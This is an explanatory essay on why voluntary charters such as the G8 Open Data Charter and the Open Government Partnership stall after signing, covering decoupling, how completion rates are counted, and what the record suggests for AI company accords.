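# Why voluntary technology charters stall after signing, and what that means for AI accords

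## What voluntary charters are and how follow-through is measured

A voluntary charter, or accord, is a public text whose signatories, either governments or companies, promise to act in certain ways. The text itself sets no legal penalty for failing to do so. Since 2011, dozens of governments have made such promises about releasing official data and opening their decisions to the public, and since 2023, leading AI companies have signed accords on testing and securing their models. Each promised action is a commitment. Under some charters, the signatory decides what a commitment requires. Under others, it writes a dated plan with milestones and a responsible agency, and an independent reviewer (a person or body outside the signatory) judges whether it met the commitment.

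A signatory that breaks its promise can still face consequences. Voters, customers, campaign groups or fellow signatories may notice, and legislators may respond with a law. Whether those pressures can substitute for a penalty depends partly on the signatory's reasons for signing.

### Why governments and companies sign

The most obvious reason to sign a voluntary charter is reputation. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) analyses voluntary sustainability standards, the labels that producers of timber, fish or coffee earn by following social and environmental rules. Some firms join to get a higher price, some because campaign groups are watching them, and some because their managers think it right. Shoppers cannot see how a firm behaves, which makes a label valuable but may also tempt a firm to take credit for rules it doesn't follow.

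Governments also sign to coordinate with each other and to learn what is feasible. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, observed that governments dislike breaching treaties, so they negotiate easy targets when they are unsure what they can achieve. A non-binding text lets them aim higher. In the European effort against acid rain, a binding 1988 protocol froze nitrogen oxide emissions, while a smaller group of states made a non-binding promise to cut theirs by 30%. Case studies suggest that the promise led those states to cut more than they otherwise would have. Germany learned from joint monitoring under the same effort that acid rain from abroad was harming its territory, and it then favoured stricter rules. Companies have similar reasons. Voluntary measures let them try out different methods and follow one approach across countries with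 different legal systems, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*.

Firms may also restrain themselves to head off a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled consumers for whom organising politically is costly. In the model, firms that restrain themselves early can make a campaign for regulation not worth the trouble. They tested this on releases of toxic chemicals, using conservation group membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases as the threat grew. This motive does not explain every case, since *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000) points out that public voluntary agreements also appear where there is no strong threat of regulation. A signatory may also be preparing for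 a law. The companies that made AI commitments to the White House in 2023 said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The motive for signing probably affects follow-through. A company that signed to stop a bill has less reason to continue once the bill fails, whereas a government that signed to learn may still want the results.

### Adoption, implementation and effect

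A charter can fail at three stages. At adoption, the governments or companies whose conduct matters most may refuse to sign, or may sign only after weakening the text. At implementation, signatories may not do what they promised. At the effect stage, they may keep their promises without changing anything. Suppose a ministry signs a charter that commits it to publishing its contracts. The charter fails at implementation if the ministry never publishes them, and at the effect stage if it publishes them all on time but no journalist, auditor or rival bidder reads them.

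Good results at one stage are weak evidence of good results at the next. Raustiala separates compliance, which is a match between behaviour and a rule, from effectiveness, which is the change in behaviour that the rule causes. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway, so recorded compliance was nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect on whaling. Even that record was unreliable, because evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data. In the 1990s, the former Soviet states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had collapsed and pollution fell with output.

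A rule can also change behaviour when most people break it. Most drivers on American freeways exceed the speed limit, yet the limit seems to hold speeds down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists travelling above 80 miles an hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months. The limit had evidently restrained some drivers, many of them visitors from other states. To judge a charter's effect, an analyst therefore has to estimate what signatories would have done without it. Natural experiments like Montana's are rare, and most such estimates are informed guesses.

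### Why promises and practice come apart

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) introduced the idea to explain why organisations take on so many offices, programmes and procedures that do little to coordinate their work. People come to regard certain structures, such as a personnel department or a safety programme, as the proper way to handle a problem. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, which brings trust and resources whether or not the work improves. Meyer and Rowan called these shared beliefs myths, and described much of the conformity to them as ceremony.

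Official structures adopted to win trust then interfere with the work itself, because general rules fit particular cases badly and often conflict with one another. Managers who checked closely whether practice matched the structure would document the mismatch and endanger that trust, so they keep the two apart. They state goals vaguely, leave the work to professionals, avoid collecting data on results and make inspection a formality. Meyer and Rowan give the example "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." A hospital is accountable for giving the accepted treatment and pays less attention to cure rates. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Staff often believe in the structure and work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

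Meyer and Rowan expected the gap to be wider when outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as with schooling, than when they can, as with a car. If so, it should be harder to fake follow-through on a promise to publish a named dataset by June than on a promise to manage the risks of a new technology responsibly.

Share buybacks show how a company's practice can differ from its stated policy. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations were under pressure to show that they had their managers under control, and many announced programmes to buy back their own shares. *Explaining Institutional Decoupling* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) found that some carried out the programmes while others largely did not. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) describes a similar gap among governments. It argues that states often ratify human rights treaties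 for show, and that abuses sometimes get worse afterwards.

Not every such gap reflects bad faith. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without firm-wide direction, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. Exposure may push a firm that is faking to follow through, but it will do little for one that never told its subsidiaries what it had promised.

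Whoever asked for the promise may not have wanted it kept, either. *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the literature's standard assumption that policymakers sincerely support the practices they promote. If a government mainly wanted an announcement, a signature without follow-through may have satisfied both the government and the signatory.

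*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) adds another kind of decoupling, between means and ends, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy does not produce the intended result. Bromley and Powell consider this kind more common and more consequential today, because growing demands for accountability push organisations to follow their policies even when nobody knows whether those policies work. They say it leads to increasingly complex internal structures, perpetual reform and the diversion of resources from the organisation's core goals.

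For example, a company may meet every rule of an environmental label while the river beside its factory gets no cleaner. Wijen's survey of the evidence shows that this can happen. Some studies of sustainability standards found social or environmental improvement, others found only modest improvement, and others found none or even a negative relation. Research has concentrated on whether companies carry out their programmes, and in 2024 *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* still urged scholars to turn to what the programmes change.

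Wijen also argued that closing the gap between policy and practice can widen the gap between means and ends. To stop firms from signing and doing nothing, the people who run a standard write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But uniform rules work badly in complicated and varied situations, and they discourage participants from using their own judgement about the goal. Wijen thought designers could soften this conflict, for instance by adapting rules to local conditions and getting participants to adopt the goal as their own, but could not remove it where causes and results are hard to observe.

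### How the measure changes the verdict

Completion refers only to how far a signatory carried out a commitment, and the reported figure depends on how the reviewer counts.

Suppose a government's plan has ten commitments. By the deadline, the government has completed three, substantially completed three more, made limited progress on two and not started the other two. The completion rate is 30% if only finished work counts, and 60% if substantial completion counts too. If the last four commitments were also the hardest, and the government had left some of them out of the plan from the start, both rates would be higher for the same work.

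| Commitments in the plan | Complete | Complete or substantially complete |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 3 of 10 (30%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Eight, without the two it never started | 3 of 8 (37.5%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Six, without any of the four hardest | 3 of 6 (50%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The government in the last row could report that it had at least substantially kept every promise, even though it did nothing beyond what the government in the first row did.

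The same thing happens with real figures. Outside researchers grade commitments made under the Open Government Partnership, a voluntary initiative of governments, on a scale from not started through limited and substantial to complete. Falla (2017), in *Why OGP Commitments Fall Behind*, compared countries' first action plans with their later ones at the midpoint of each plan. The share of commitments at least substantially complete rose from 50% to 56%, while the share fully complete fell from 26% to 21%, so follow-through improved by one measure and worsened by the other.

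Falla's percentages also exclude commitments that governments had formally withdrawn and those whose status was unclear. This is reasonable given the patchy record, but it means a government can remove a failure from the count by withdrawing the commitment. The percentages give every commitment equal weight, although Falla acknowledges that commitments differ in ambition, scope and cost. He does not treat an unfinished commitment as a failure in itself, or a rate of 100% as the obvious ideal, because the Partnership's founding documents encourage governments to promise more than they may manage in two years.

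Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, made a similar argument against scholars who had found that states mostly obey treaties without much enforcement. They imagined a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, finds equally few in the one that has cut rehearsals by 75%, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that this district's orchestra switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, so Downs and his co-authors wanted to measure depth as well as compliance. Depth is the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

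The more an agreement demands, the more its members are tempted to cheat. In one model, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them, and each can punish cheating by returning to high tariffs for a time. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperation. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions. By this logic, charters should hold only where they demand little, because they carry no formal punishment.

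Raustiala's evidence partly conflicts with the tariff model. Governments around the North Sea made both binding and non-binding agreements on marine pollution, and the non-binding ones were far more ambitious. They set percentage cuts for major pollutants, senior politicians regularly reviewed progress, and governments later made some of the same commitments binding. Raustiala admits that the evidence for non-binding accords is not robust and suspects that they work best among liberal democracies, which are used to outside scrutiny. Still, the North Sea case suggests that clear targets and regular high-level review can support more demanding promises than the tariff model would allow. Either way, a completion rate means little without a record of how demanding the commitments were and which ones the signatory dropped.

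### Open data and open government as evidence

Open data is information that anyone may freely use, reuse and share, usually in a format that software can read. One example is a downloadable table of government contracts with a licence permitting reuse. Open government is the wider aim that officials should disclose what they do, let citizens take part in decisions and answer for the results. Campaigners and reform-minded officials have pursued both largely through voluntary charters. Piotrowski, Berliner and Ingrams (2022) recount in *The Power of Partnership in Open Government* that eight governments launched the Open Government Partnership in 2011 and that it had 78 member countries by 2019. They conclude that it influenced policy and helped to produce reform, though many people had feared it would be ineffective.

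This history is useful for thinking about AI accords mainly because it is long and reviewers graded progress. By 2017, Falla could draw on midpoint grades for 1,865 commitments in 58 countries, along with reviewers' notes on why many had stalled. AI companies made their first major commitments to a government only in 2023. Some of the difficulties also seem similar, since a vague promise is hard to check whether a ministry or a company made it.

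The likeness between governments and companies is weakest on competition. A company that delays a product for safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not, whereas a ministry that publishes its budget does not lose citizens to a neighbouring country that keeps its own secret. This puts the company much closer to the countries in the tariff model, each tempted to cheat while the other complies. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures are less likely to shift whole markets and supply chains, so even a well-meaning company may struggle with a commitment that depends on others acting too. Governments, however, face elections and changes of minister, which can leave no one who remembers making a commitment.

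## The G8 Open Data Charter and the International Open Data Charter

On 18 June 2013, at a summit at Lough Erne in Northern Ireland, the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the G8's *Open Data Charter* (2013). They promised to publish official data, by the end of 2015 at the latest, in forms that anyone could find and reuse. In October 2015, a wider group of governments launched a successor, the International Open Data Charter, which any national or local government can adopt.

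Neither charter has its own permanent reviewer. Most of the evidence on follow-through comes from campaign groups, think tanks and university researchers, who measured different things and sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same government.

### What the G8 governments promised

The G8 charter has five principles. One of them, open data by default, means that a government publishes its data unless it has a legitimate reason, such as privacy, to withhold it. The other four cover the quality and quantity of data, its usability by everyone, its release to improve governance, and its release to encourage innovation. The leaders used cautious language, agreeing to "orient" their governments towards openness by default and to act within their "national political and legal frameworks".

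A G8 technical annex of the same date was more specific. In it, the governments undertook to publish 14 categories of high-value data progressively, with examples such as company registers, crime statistics, postcodes and bus timetables. They promised to start with four key datasets, covering national statistics, maps, elections and budgets. These would be available from June 2013, the month of the summit, and the governments would work on improving their detail and accessibility by December. They also promised to use file formats that software can read, and to support licences that allow free reuse "save for exceptional circumstances".

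Each government would write a national action plan for how and when it would do all this. The plans were due at the end of 2013 according to the charter, but in October 2013 according to the annex. The members would review progress at their 2014 meeting and report every year through the G8's own Accountability Working Group.

The G8 charter was fairly demanding for a voluntary agreement, with named datasets, dates and scheduled reviews. But each government decided what went into its plan, and the signatories were the only formal reviewers.

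### Grading the plans

The G8 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that checks what members do after summits, reviewed the plans in June 2014 with the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. In *2013 Lough Erne G8 Summit Final Compliance Report*, Koceku, Correa Ochoa and colleagues (2014) gave +1 to a member whose plan addressed all five principles and set a timeline for meeting the 2015 deadline. A partial plan, or action on only some principles, earned 0. No member received −1, the score for having no plan and showing no sign of action. France, Italy, Japan, Russia, the UK and the European Union scored +1, while Canada, Germany and the US scored 0, for an average of +0.67.

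Under these rules, a government could earn full marks before it released any new datasets. Russia scored +1 because it had adopted a plan on 30 October 2013 that scheduled publication under an open licence for the last quarter of 2014. An analyst from the Moscow university graded Russia, but any reviewer applying the rules would probably have reached the same result. Germany had no plan but avoided −1 because it had launched a trial data portal.

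A month later, the Sunlight Foundation's *G8 Open Data Charter Action Plan* (2014) compared the wording of the plans with the charter's promises. Sunlight, an American group that campaigned for open government, reported that four countries had missed the October deadline and that Germany's plan was still missing nine months later. Some delays were trivial. The UK published its plan on 1 November and France on 8 November, so both missed the annex's deadline but met the charter's.

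Sunlight was more concerned about what the plans said. Italy had put openness by default into legislation, Canada into a mandatory policy and the US into an executive order, but France promised only to "move towards" it. Most governments also hesitated over fees. Only Canada promised to review its existing charges and work to eliminate them, with a date of December 2015. The American and Japanese plans contained no promise about fees. The British government admitted that some public bodies depended on income from selling data, and said in a related policy paper that it had "no current plans" to release some datasets free of charge.

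The British case shows why a general promise of free data was hard to keep. If a mapping agency pays its staff partly from sales, someone has to replace that income before the agency can give its maps away, and the leaders at Lough Erne had not said who would.

### Grading progress

In March 2015, *Open Data in the G8* (Castro and Korte, 2015) assessed what the governments had done since signing. Castro and Korte, of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that promotes the use of data in business and government, read official documents and outside assessments, interviewed experts in each country, and awarded up to 20 points for each principle. For openness by default, for instance, a country could earn 10 points for a binding policy and 10 for following it. By then every signatory, including Germany, had a plan.

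| Signatory | Koceku and colleagues: the plan, June 2014 (−1 to +1) | Castro and Korte: progress, March 2015 (out of 100) | Castro and Korte: key datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +1 | 90 | Released |
| Canada | 0 | 80 | Scheduled |
| United States | 0 | 80 | Scheduled |
| France | +1 | 65 | Scheduled |
| Italy | +1 | 35 | Not released |
| Japan | +1 | 30 | Scheduled |
| Germany | 0 | 25 | Scheduled |
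| Russia | +1 | 5 | Not released |

The five countries with full marks for their plans averaged 45 points for progress, and the three with partial marks averaged 62. Eight countries are too few to support a general rule, but a complete plan did not guarantee follow-through.

Russia had the starkest contrast between plan and progress, with the top grade for its plan but 5 points out of 100 for progress, all for sometimes using an open licence. In January 2015, its national portal held 2,424 datasets, the fewest of the eight. Castro and Korte describe a government much more interested in the economic uses of data than in transparency. Russia had applied to join the Open Government Partnership, then withdrew to avoid making strong commitments on transparency. It left the G8 in 2014, the year members were supposed to review one another's progress.

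The verdicts on the US conflict more directly, and no one was responsible for deciding which was right. Koceku and colleagues marked the country down because it had "no plans on making open data a default", whereas Castro and Korte gave it 20 points out of 20 on that principle. They probably disagreed because the American commitment was in the executive order that Sunlight mentioned, while Koceku's team graded the country's Second Open Government National Action Plan.

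Castro and Korte's scores have weaknesses. Each question allowed only two or three possible marks, and 10 of the 100 points depended on whether a government had funded data innovation, which the charter did not clearly require. Castro and Korte warned against judging a portal by its size. Canada's portal held 214,033 datasets, more than any other, but all but about 8,000 were geospatial files such as map coordinates. An Open Government Partnership review had also found that the Canadian government reported about 35% more datasets than the portal contained.

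Counts differ even for the four key datasets, which should have been easier to judge because the governments had named them and promised to make them available immediately. According to Castro and Korte, only the UK had released them by March 2015. Two months earlier, the Web Foundation's *Open Data Barometer highlights the need for governments to increase open data* (2015) reported that almost half of the G7 (the G8 without Russia) were still not publishing them, which implies that a small majority were. The two organisations must have applied different tests.

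The UK government also kept a tracker, *Transparency and open data* (2014). A year after the summit, it listed the elections dataset as complete and statistics, maps and budgets as "on track". It named the body responsible for each dataset but gave no completion dates. Nine months later, Castro and Korte awarded the UK full marks for the key datasets. Either the government had finished the other three in the meantime or the think tank applied a looser standard.

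Even the UK, the leading country, followed the wider list in the annex selectively. Alonso (2015), the Web Foundation's open data manager, noted that the UK was the only G7 country with an open company register, one of the examples in the annex. Postcodes were another example, but the British government sold its Postal Address File when it privatised the national mail service. In the same year, the French postal service released postcodes as open data.

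### After the 2015 deadline

The British plan said that the main progress reporting would go through the G8 in June 2014 and June 2015, but it is unclear whether the G8's annual reports on the charter ever appeared. The outside reviews all came out before the final deadline at the end of 2015, so none of them could judge whether governments met it. The charter never formally ended, but reformers moved on to a broader one.

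Governments, international bodies, campaign groups and companies jointly drafted the International Open Data Charter. They kept openness by default and added a principle that datasets should be comparable and work together. The Web Foundation's *Seventeen Governments Adopt the New International Open Data Charter* (2015) announced the first adopters, nine countries and eight local governments, at an Open Government Partnership summit in Mexico. The announcement included a promise that "a robust, independent measurement process" would hold them to their commitments. France, Italy and the UK were the only G8 signatories among the first adopters. Canada had joined by 2018, but Germany, Japan, Russia and the US had not.

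According to the Open Data Charter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, for a government to adopt the Charter, a senior official must issue a public statement that names a responsible agency and a contact person. The statement must also describe how the government will carry out the principles, set deadlines for specific actions, and explain how the government will track its own progress. The statement is in effect a short action plan, and the adopter chooses both the deadlines and how to check whether they are met.

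Checks after adoption are much looser. Adopters should publish a yearly progress update and take part in recognised outside assessments, and they stay eligible by showing continued commitment. The guidance names no one to review the yearly updates and describes no procedure for removing an adopter that has stopped trying. The charter's staff offer a guide that matches the principles to indicators in existing international indexes and lists the commitments those indexes cannot measure or have not measured. Reliance on indexes that other organisations run for their own purposes seems to have replaced the independent process announced in 2015.

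The charter may have spread more easily because it required little of the governments that adopted it. By 2017 more than 15 national and 25 local governments had done so, and in September 2020 the City of Winnipeg's *International Open Data Charter adopted* (2020) reported a total of over 70.

### The G20 principles and the five-country review

The Group of Twenty (G20), which brings together the largest economies, based its 2015 G20 Anti-Corruption Open Data Principles on the International Open Data Charter. The text applies the Charter's six principles to data that can expose corruption, such as spending records, contracts and political donations. Governments agreed to "work towards" the principles in light of their national contexts, and to carry out several of the actions "where possible" or "to the extent possible". They set no deadlines and appointed no outside reviewer, but promised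 to report regularly to the public on progress. At their request, the OECD, an intergovernmental research and policy body, prepared the *Compendium of good practices on the publication and reuse of open data* (2017).

In *Connecting the Dots* (Vrushi and Hodess, 2017), researchers from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, worked with the Web Foundation to check five G20 members. They picked ten datasets that matter for detecting corruption and asked nine questions about each, based on the principles. A dataset scored 9 if it met every criterion and 0 if the government did not publish it online. France averaged 5.4, Brazil 3.5, Germany 2.8, South Africa 1.6 and Indonesia 1.5.

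Governments were more willing to release some kinds of data than others, a difference the averages don't show. All five published their budgets, which scored 7.2 on average. Only Brazil published records of actual spending, and only France published a register of lobbyists, which was voluntary and covered only its parliament. Transparency International's *Open data* reports that none of the five had a public register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies, though all had shown some commitment to the idea at a London summit in 2016. Governments may have been slower to publish spending, lobbying and ownership records because these can embarrass particular people, whereas a budget sets out what a government intends to spend.

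Vrushi and Hodess called implementation inadequate. Their information dates from November 2016, about a year after the G20 agreed on the principles, so some of the governments may have needed more time. But the Open Government Partnership's later *Broken Links* also found that very few countries publish the data most useful against political corruption.

### How much government data became open

The Open Data Barometer is the longest comparable record of what governments published. The Web Foundation's researchers looked for the same 15 kinds of dataset in every country, including budgets, maps, company registers and election results. To count as fully open, a dataset had to be online, machine-readable, downloadable in bulk, free of charge and openly licensed. The fourth edition, the *Global Report* of 2017, covered 1,725 datasets in 115 countries.

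| Share of datasets | First edition | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | 7% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Machine-readable | 37% | 41% | 55% | 53% |
| Openly licensed | 12% | 14% | 24% | 26% |

Governments made progress on formats and licences, but the share of datasets that passed every test was no higher in the fourth edition than in the first, partly because the sample grew from 77 countries to 115. The test is also strict, since a dataset that fails one criterion counts as closed. If governments had added an open licence to every dataset that met all the other criteria, the fully open share would have risen from 7% to 15%. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that a separate survey, the Global Open Data Index, examined 1,410 datasets in 94 places and found about 10% of them open.

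The worldwide figure includes many governments that had promised nothing. The Open Data Barometer (2018) therefore looked only at 30 governments that had adopted the International Open Data Charter or belonged to the G20, and found that 19% of their datasets were fully open. It attributed most of the increase from 7% to dropping weaker performers from the sample. It considered 19% a modest result for governments that had committed to openness by default, and noted that the phrase still had no agreed definition.

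The 30 governments scored two to three times as high overall as the 115 in the previous edition, which the researchers took as a sign that commitments matter. It might equally mean that governments already good at open data were more likely to sign. The published scores allow a rough check, because 19 of the 30 had adopted the charter and 11 had only the G20 principles. Over five years, the median adopter gained 15 points out of 100 and the median non-adopter 14. Much of that period came before the charter existed, so the comparison cannot rule out an effect, but it gives little reason to think that adoption added much to the G20 commitment.

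Two early leaders lost ground over the five years, the UK by 4 points and the US by 11, while Mexico gained 33. The British government had replaced its strong early commitment with a policy of "open government data when appropriate". In the US, the researchers saw signs of falling investment and slower responses to freedom of information requests, and the previous edition had noted that the new administration was removing some datasets from official websites. The G8 signatories, which had started from a much higher level, gained 8 points on average, and the other 22 governments gained nearly 15.

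The researchers blamed problems with money and organisation more than hostility to openness. Most of the governments ran open data as a side project, often with a few enthusiasts uploading files by hand to a central portal. The governments launched portals and competitions before writing the policies and data standards. An initiative built this way can disappear when its sponsor leaves office, as seems to have happened in Costa Rica, Ecuador and Rwanda.

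No later survey continues the series on the same scale. The Global Data Barometer's *2nd Edition Report* (2025) covers 43 countries, mainly in Latin America, the Caribbean and Africa, and deals more broadly with how governments manage data. Its main findings, which The Living Library reposted, do not include a share of fully open datasets to compare with the earlier 7% and 19%. They describe a "stark gap between policy and practice" and former open data champions that are struggling to sustain their efforts. The problem evidently persisted a decade after the 2015 deadline, but these findings are not enough to determine whether it has grown.

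### What the plans added and what a reviewer might have changed

The action plans produced some results that the charter alone might not have. In *What can we learn from the G8 Open Data Charter Action Plan?*, Sunlight's companion article, Chan (2014) credited Canada and the UK with promising to inventory all the data their governments held, published or not, which the charter had not asked for. People cannot request a dataset that they do not know exists. The UK also shared the software behind its portal so that other governments could build their own. Because the plans were public, Sunlight could compare France's "move towards" with Italy's legislation and show where a commitment was weak.

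However, much of this detail was wasted because there was no standing reviewer. Canada had given a date for its work on fees, but nobody was responsible for checking in December 2015 whether the fees had gone. Governments could also cite whichever verdict suited them, as Russia could with its +1. Outside groups could not guarantee that they would last, and Sunlight was no longer active by September 2020. The Open Government Partnership, by contrast, has its own review body, the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM), which assesses each member's action plan.

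A reviewer might not have changed what governments did. The UK and the US slipped back while the Barometer was publishing their scores, so publicity alone was evidently not enough to stop them. But a ranking puts a different kind of pressure on a ministry than a reviewer who asks why a particular commitment is late, so the Barometer's record is weaker evidence about reviewers than about rankings.

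Defenders of the charters can argue that their main achievement was to spread a norm, so missed deadlines are the wrong test. There is reasonably good evidence that the norm spread. Eight governments first promised openness by default, and the whole G20 later endorsed the principle and dozens of cities adopted it. All eight signatories had a national data portal by early 2015, and France later wrote the principle into its Law for a Digital Republic. But governments adopted the language of openness much faster than the practice. In 2017, only seven of the 115 governments in the Barometer had a statement on openness by default in their current policies, and the UK was already softening its own.

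The norm has had more force where legislators made it a legal obligation. European Union rules now cover six categories of high-value data, including maps, statistics and company ownership. These categories overlap heavily with the list in the G8 annex. Public bodies must provide the datasets free of charge and in machine-readable formats (data.europa.eu, 2025). How much the charter contributed to these rules is uncertain, but for France, Germany and Italy they settled the question of fees, which most of the G8 action plans had avoided.

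## How the Open Government Partnership plans and reviews commitments

Unlike the two open data charters, the Open Government Partnership has a standing reviewer. Eight governments launched the Partnership on 20 September 2011, during a meeting of the UN General Assembly, according to Wikiwand's *Open Government Partnership*. They were the United States, the United Kingdom, Norway, Brazil, Mexico, Indonesia, the Philippines and South Africa, and eight civil society leaders joined them (civil society means campaign groups, charities and other organisations outside government). A Steering Committee of governments and civil society groups runs the Partnership.

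Members endorse a general declaration on open government and make specific commitments in national action plans. Until 2026, each member wrote a new plan every two or four years with civil society groups, a process the Partnership calls co-creation, and the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) then assessed the plan. *OGP Vital Signs* (Falla Lopez, 2021) counted more than 4,500 commitments in more than 300 plans, from 76 local governments as well as the member countries. Falla Lopez also wrote the 2017 study of stalled commitments, published under the name Falla.

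### One Irish commitment from start to finish

Ireland's fourth action plan, for 2023 to 2025, has been through the whole cycle. The Department of Public Expenditure began with a one-month public consultation in March 2023. It received 71 submissions and held six workshops to discuss them with the submitters, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Ireland Action Plan Review 2023–2025* (2024). A round table of twelve members, half from government and half from civil society, met every two months at first and every six weeks towards the end.

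Several submissions raised problems with getting hold of public data, and open data became one of the plan's seven commitments. The government promised to improve the quality and quantity of data on its national portal, which already held almost 18,000 datasets, and to bring the portal's publishers and users closer together. The Partnership's online entry for the commitment, *Improve Quality and Quantity of Data on Open Data Portal*, names the department in charge and lists five milestones:

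| Milestone | Due |
|---|---|
| Publish a national open data strategy and hold the annual conference | End of 2023 |
| Pay for a fund that supports projects using open data | End of 2024 |
| Develop the portal, with more datasets, publishers and users | End of 2025 |
| Run webinars and events | End of 2025 |
| Organise technical support for small companies, charities and students | End of 2025 |

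Some of these are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a strategy exists, but the portal milestone has no target figure, so a handful of new datasets would arguably satisfy it. The department had also done half of the first milestone before it published the action plan, because it had published the strategy in November 2023.

Civil society representatives told the IRM that the final plan did not always reflect what people said in the workshops. The department replied that commitments had to fit its staffing, existing law and government priorities. The open data commitment was one of the better cases because officials and civil society had worked on it together productively.

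An IRM researcher interviewed Ireland's head of open data in June 2024, and the IRM published its review of the plan that November. The official said the portal work was meant to bring Ireland into line with European Union law, which the commitment's text had not made clear. So the law already required, or soon would require, part of what Ireland had promised voluntarily. The IRM judged the commitment clear enough to verify and relevant to open government, but expected it to bring only modest improvements. It recommended that the department specify what technical support it would offer and which events it would hold. It also asked for adequate money for the project fund in 2024, although only weeks of that year remained when the review was published.

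The last milestones fell due at the end of 2025. The Open Government Partnership posted a draft of the final assessment for public comment on 28 September 2026 and the finished version on 26 October. Its main finding was that the plan had "significantly improved public access to government datasets". This was a good result, but the public waited almost ten months after the final deadline for an independent assessment. The Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) had already issued recommendations in November 2025, in the Open Government Partnership's *Ireland Co-Creation Brief 2025* (2025), to reach officials earlier in the next cycle.

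### Who appoints, pays and checks the reviewers

The staff of the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) work inside the Support Unit, the Open Government Partnership's secretariat, but report to an International Experts Panel, which is responsible for their independence and the quality of their work. The Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Procedures Manual* (2025) gives the IRM the final say over the content of its reports.

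The panel has three members. Anyone may apply, but the Steering Committee appoints members after one of its subcommittees endorses a list of candidates. Members serve for at most four years, and the job is paid and takes 18 to 20 days a year, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Call for Applications 2026* (2026). That is enough time to check the method, sample the quality of reports and settle complaints, but not to repeat much of the reviewers' work.

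Governments help to choose the people who oversee their own reviewer, the Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM). The UK is co-chairing the Partnership in 2026–27 (UK Government, *Participation in the Seventh UK National Action Plan for Open Government*, 2026), and in February 2026 the IRM was about to start assessing the country's sixth plan, according to slides that the UK Government (2026) prepared for its own forum. Civil society groups also sit on the Steering Committee, which should limit what any one government can do. The IRM also depends on the Partnership, whose members it reviews, for its budget. A separate body would be more independent, but it would have to find its own money, and the Sunlight Foundation's disappearance shows that outside monitors may not last.

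Outside consultants write the reports. In its early years the IRM used a national expert in each country, but it now assigns researchers from four regional pools. Researchers cannot belong to any government, civil society group or international body whose work they assess. They declare their interests every year, and a taskforce of the experts panel rules on doubtful cases.

Under the manual, a person with an actual conflict of interest must be dismissed or not hired, while a perceived or potential conflict may need only precautions. The taskforce seems to apply this rule flexibly. In the year to March 2026, it considered two cases and found a perceived conflict in both. The Open Government Partnership's *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26* (2026) discloses that one case also involved an actual conflict over a single commitment, which the taskforce handled with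 precautions. This was more lenient than the written rule, though it may have been sensible if someone else could assess the commitment.

A researcher's draft goes to IRM staff, then to an outside expert and, where relevant, to the Support Unit. The government's contact official and the national forum have 21 days to comment before the draft is published, and the public then has 14 days. Seeing the draft early lets officials correct mistakes, but it also lets them press for more favorable wording. The IRM must tell the government's contact how it handled these comments, and it publishes the public's comments.

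The IRM reviews commitments on a small budget. In 2025/26 it published 48 documents: 24 final assessments (Results Reports), 11 briefs for governments about to draft a plan, 10 reviews of new plans, two country histories and one report on local governments. It worked with 80 outside researchers, reviewers, copy editors and translators, and spent $256,493 on top of salaries. That is about $5,300 per document, which is probably enough for interviews and document checks but not for a detailed audit of a ministry.

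### Completion, ambition and early results

The Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) gives each commitment separate grades for how much of it the government carried out, how much change it could bring, and how much change it brought.

| What the IRM grades | When | Current grades | Earlier grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | After the plan ends | No evidence available, not started, limited, substantial, complete | Similar, with a separate grade for withdrawn commitments |
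| Ambition, now called potential for results | After the government submits the plan | Unclear, modest, substantial | None, minor, moderate, transformative |
| Early results | After the plan ends | No notable results, moderate, significant | Top grades of major and outstanding |

"Substantial" means different things in the first two rows. Substantial completion means the government did most of what it promised, while substantial potential means the commitment, if kept, would bring binding and lasting change across government. A new website, training course or pilot project usually has modest potential, however well the government carries it out. The wording can still confuse readers. For example, the Partnership's page for the Irish open data commitment shows the IRM's grade of "modest" beside an ambition rating of "low".

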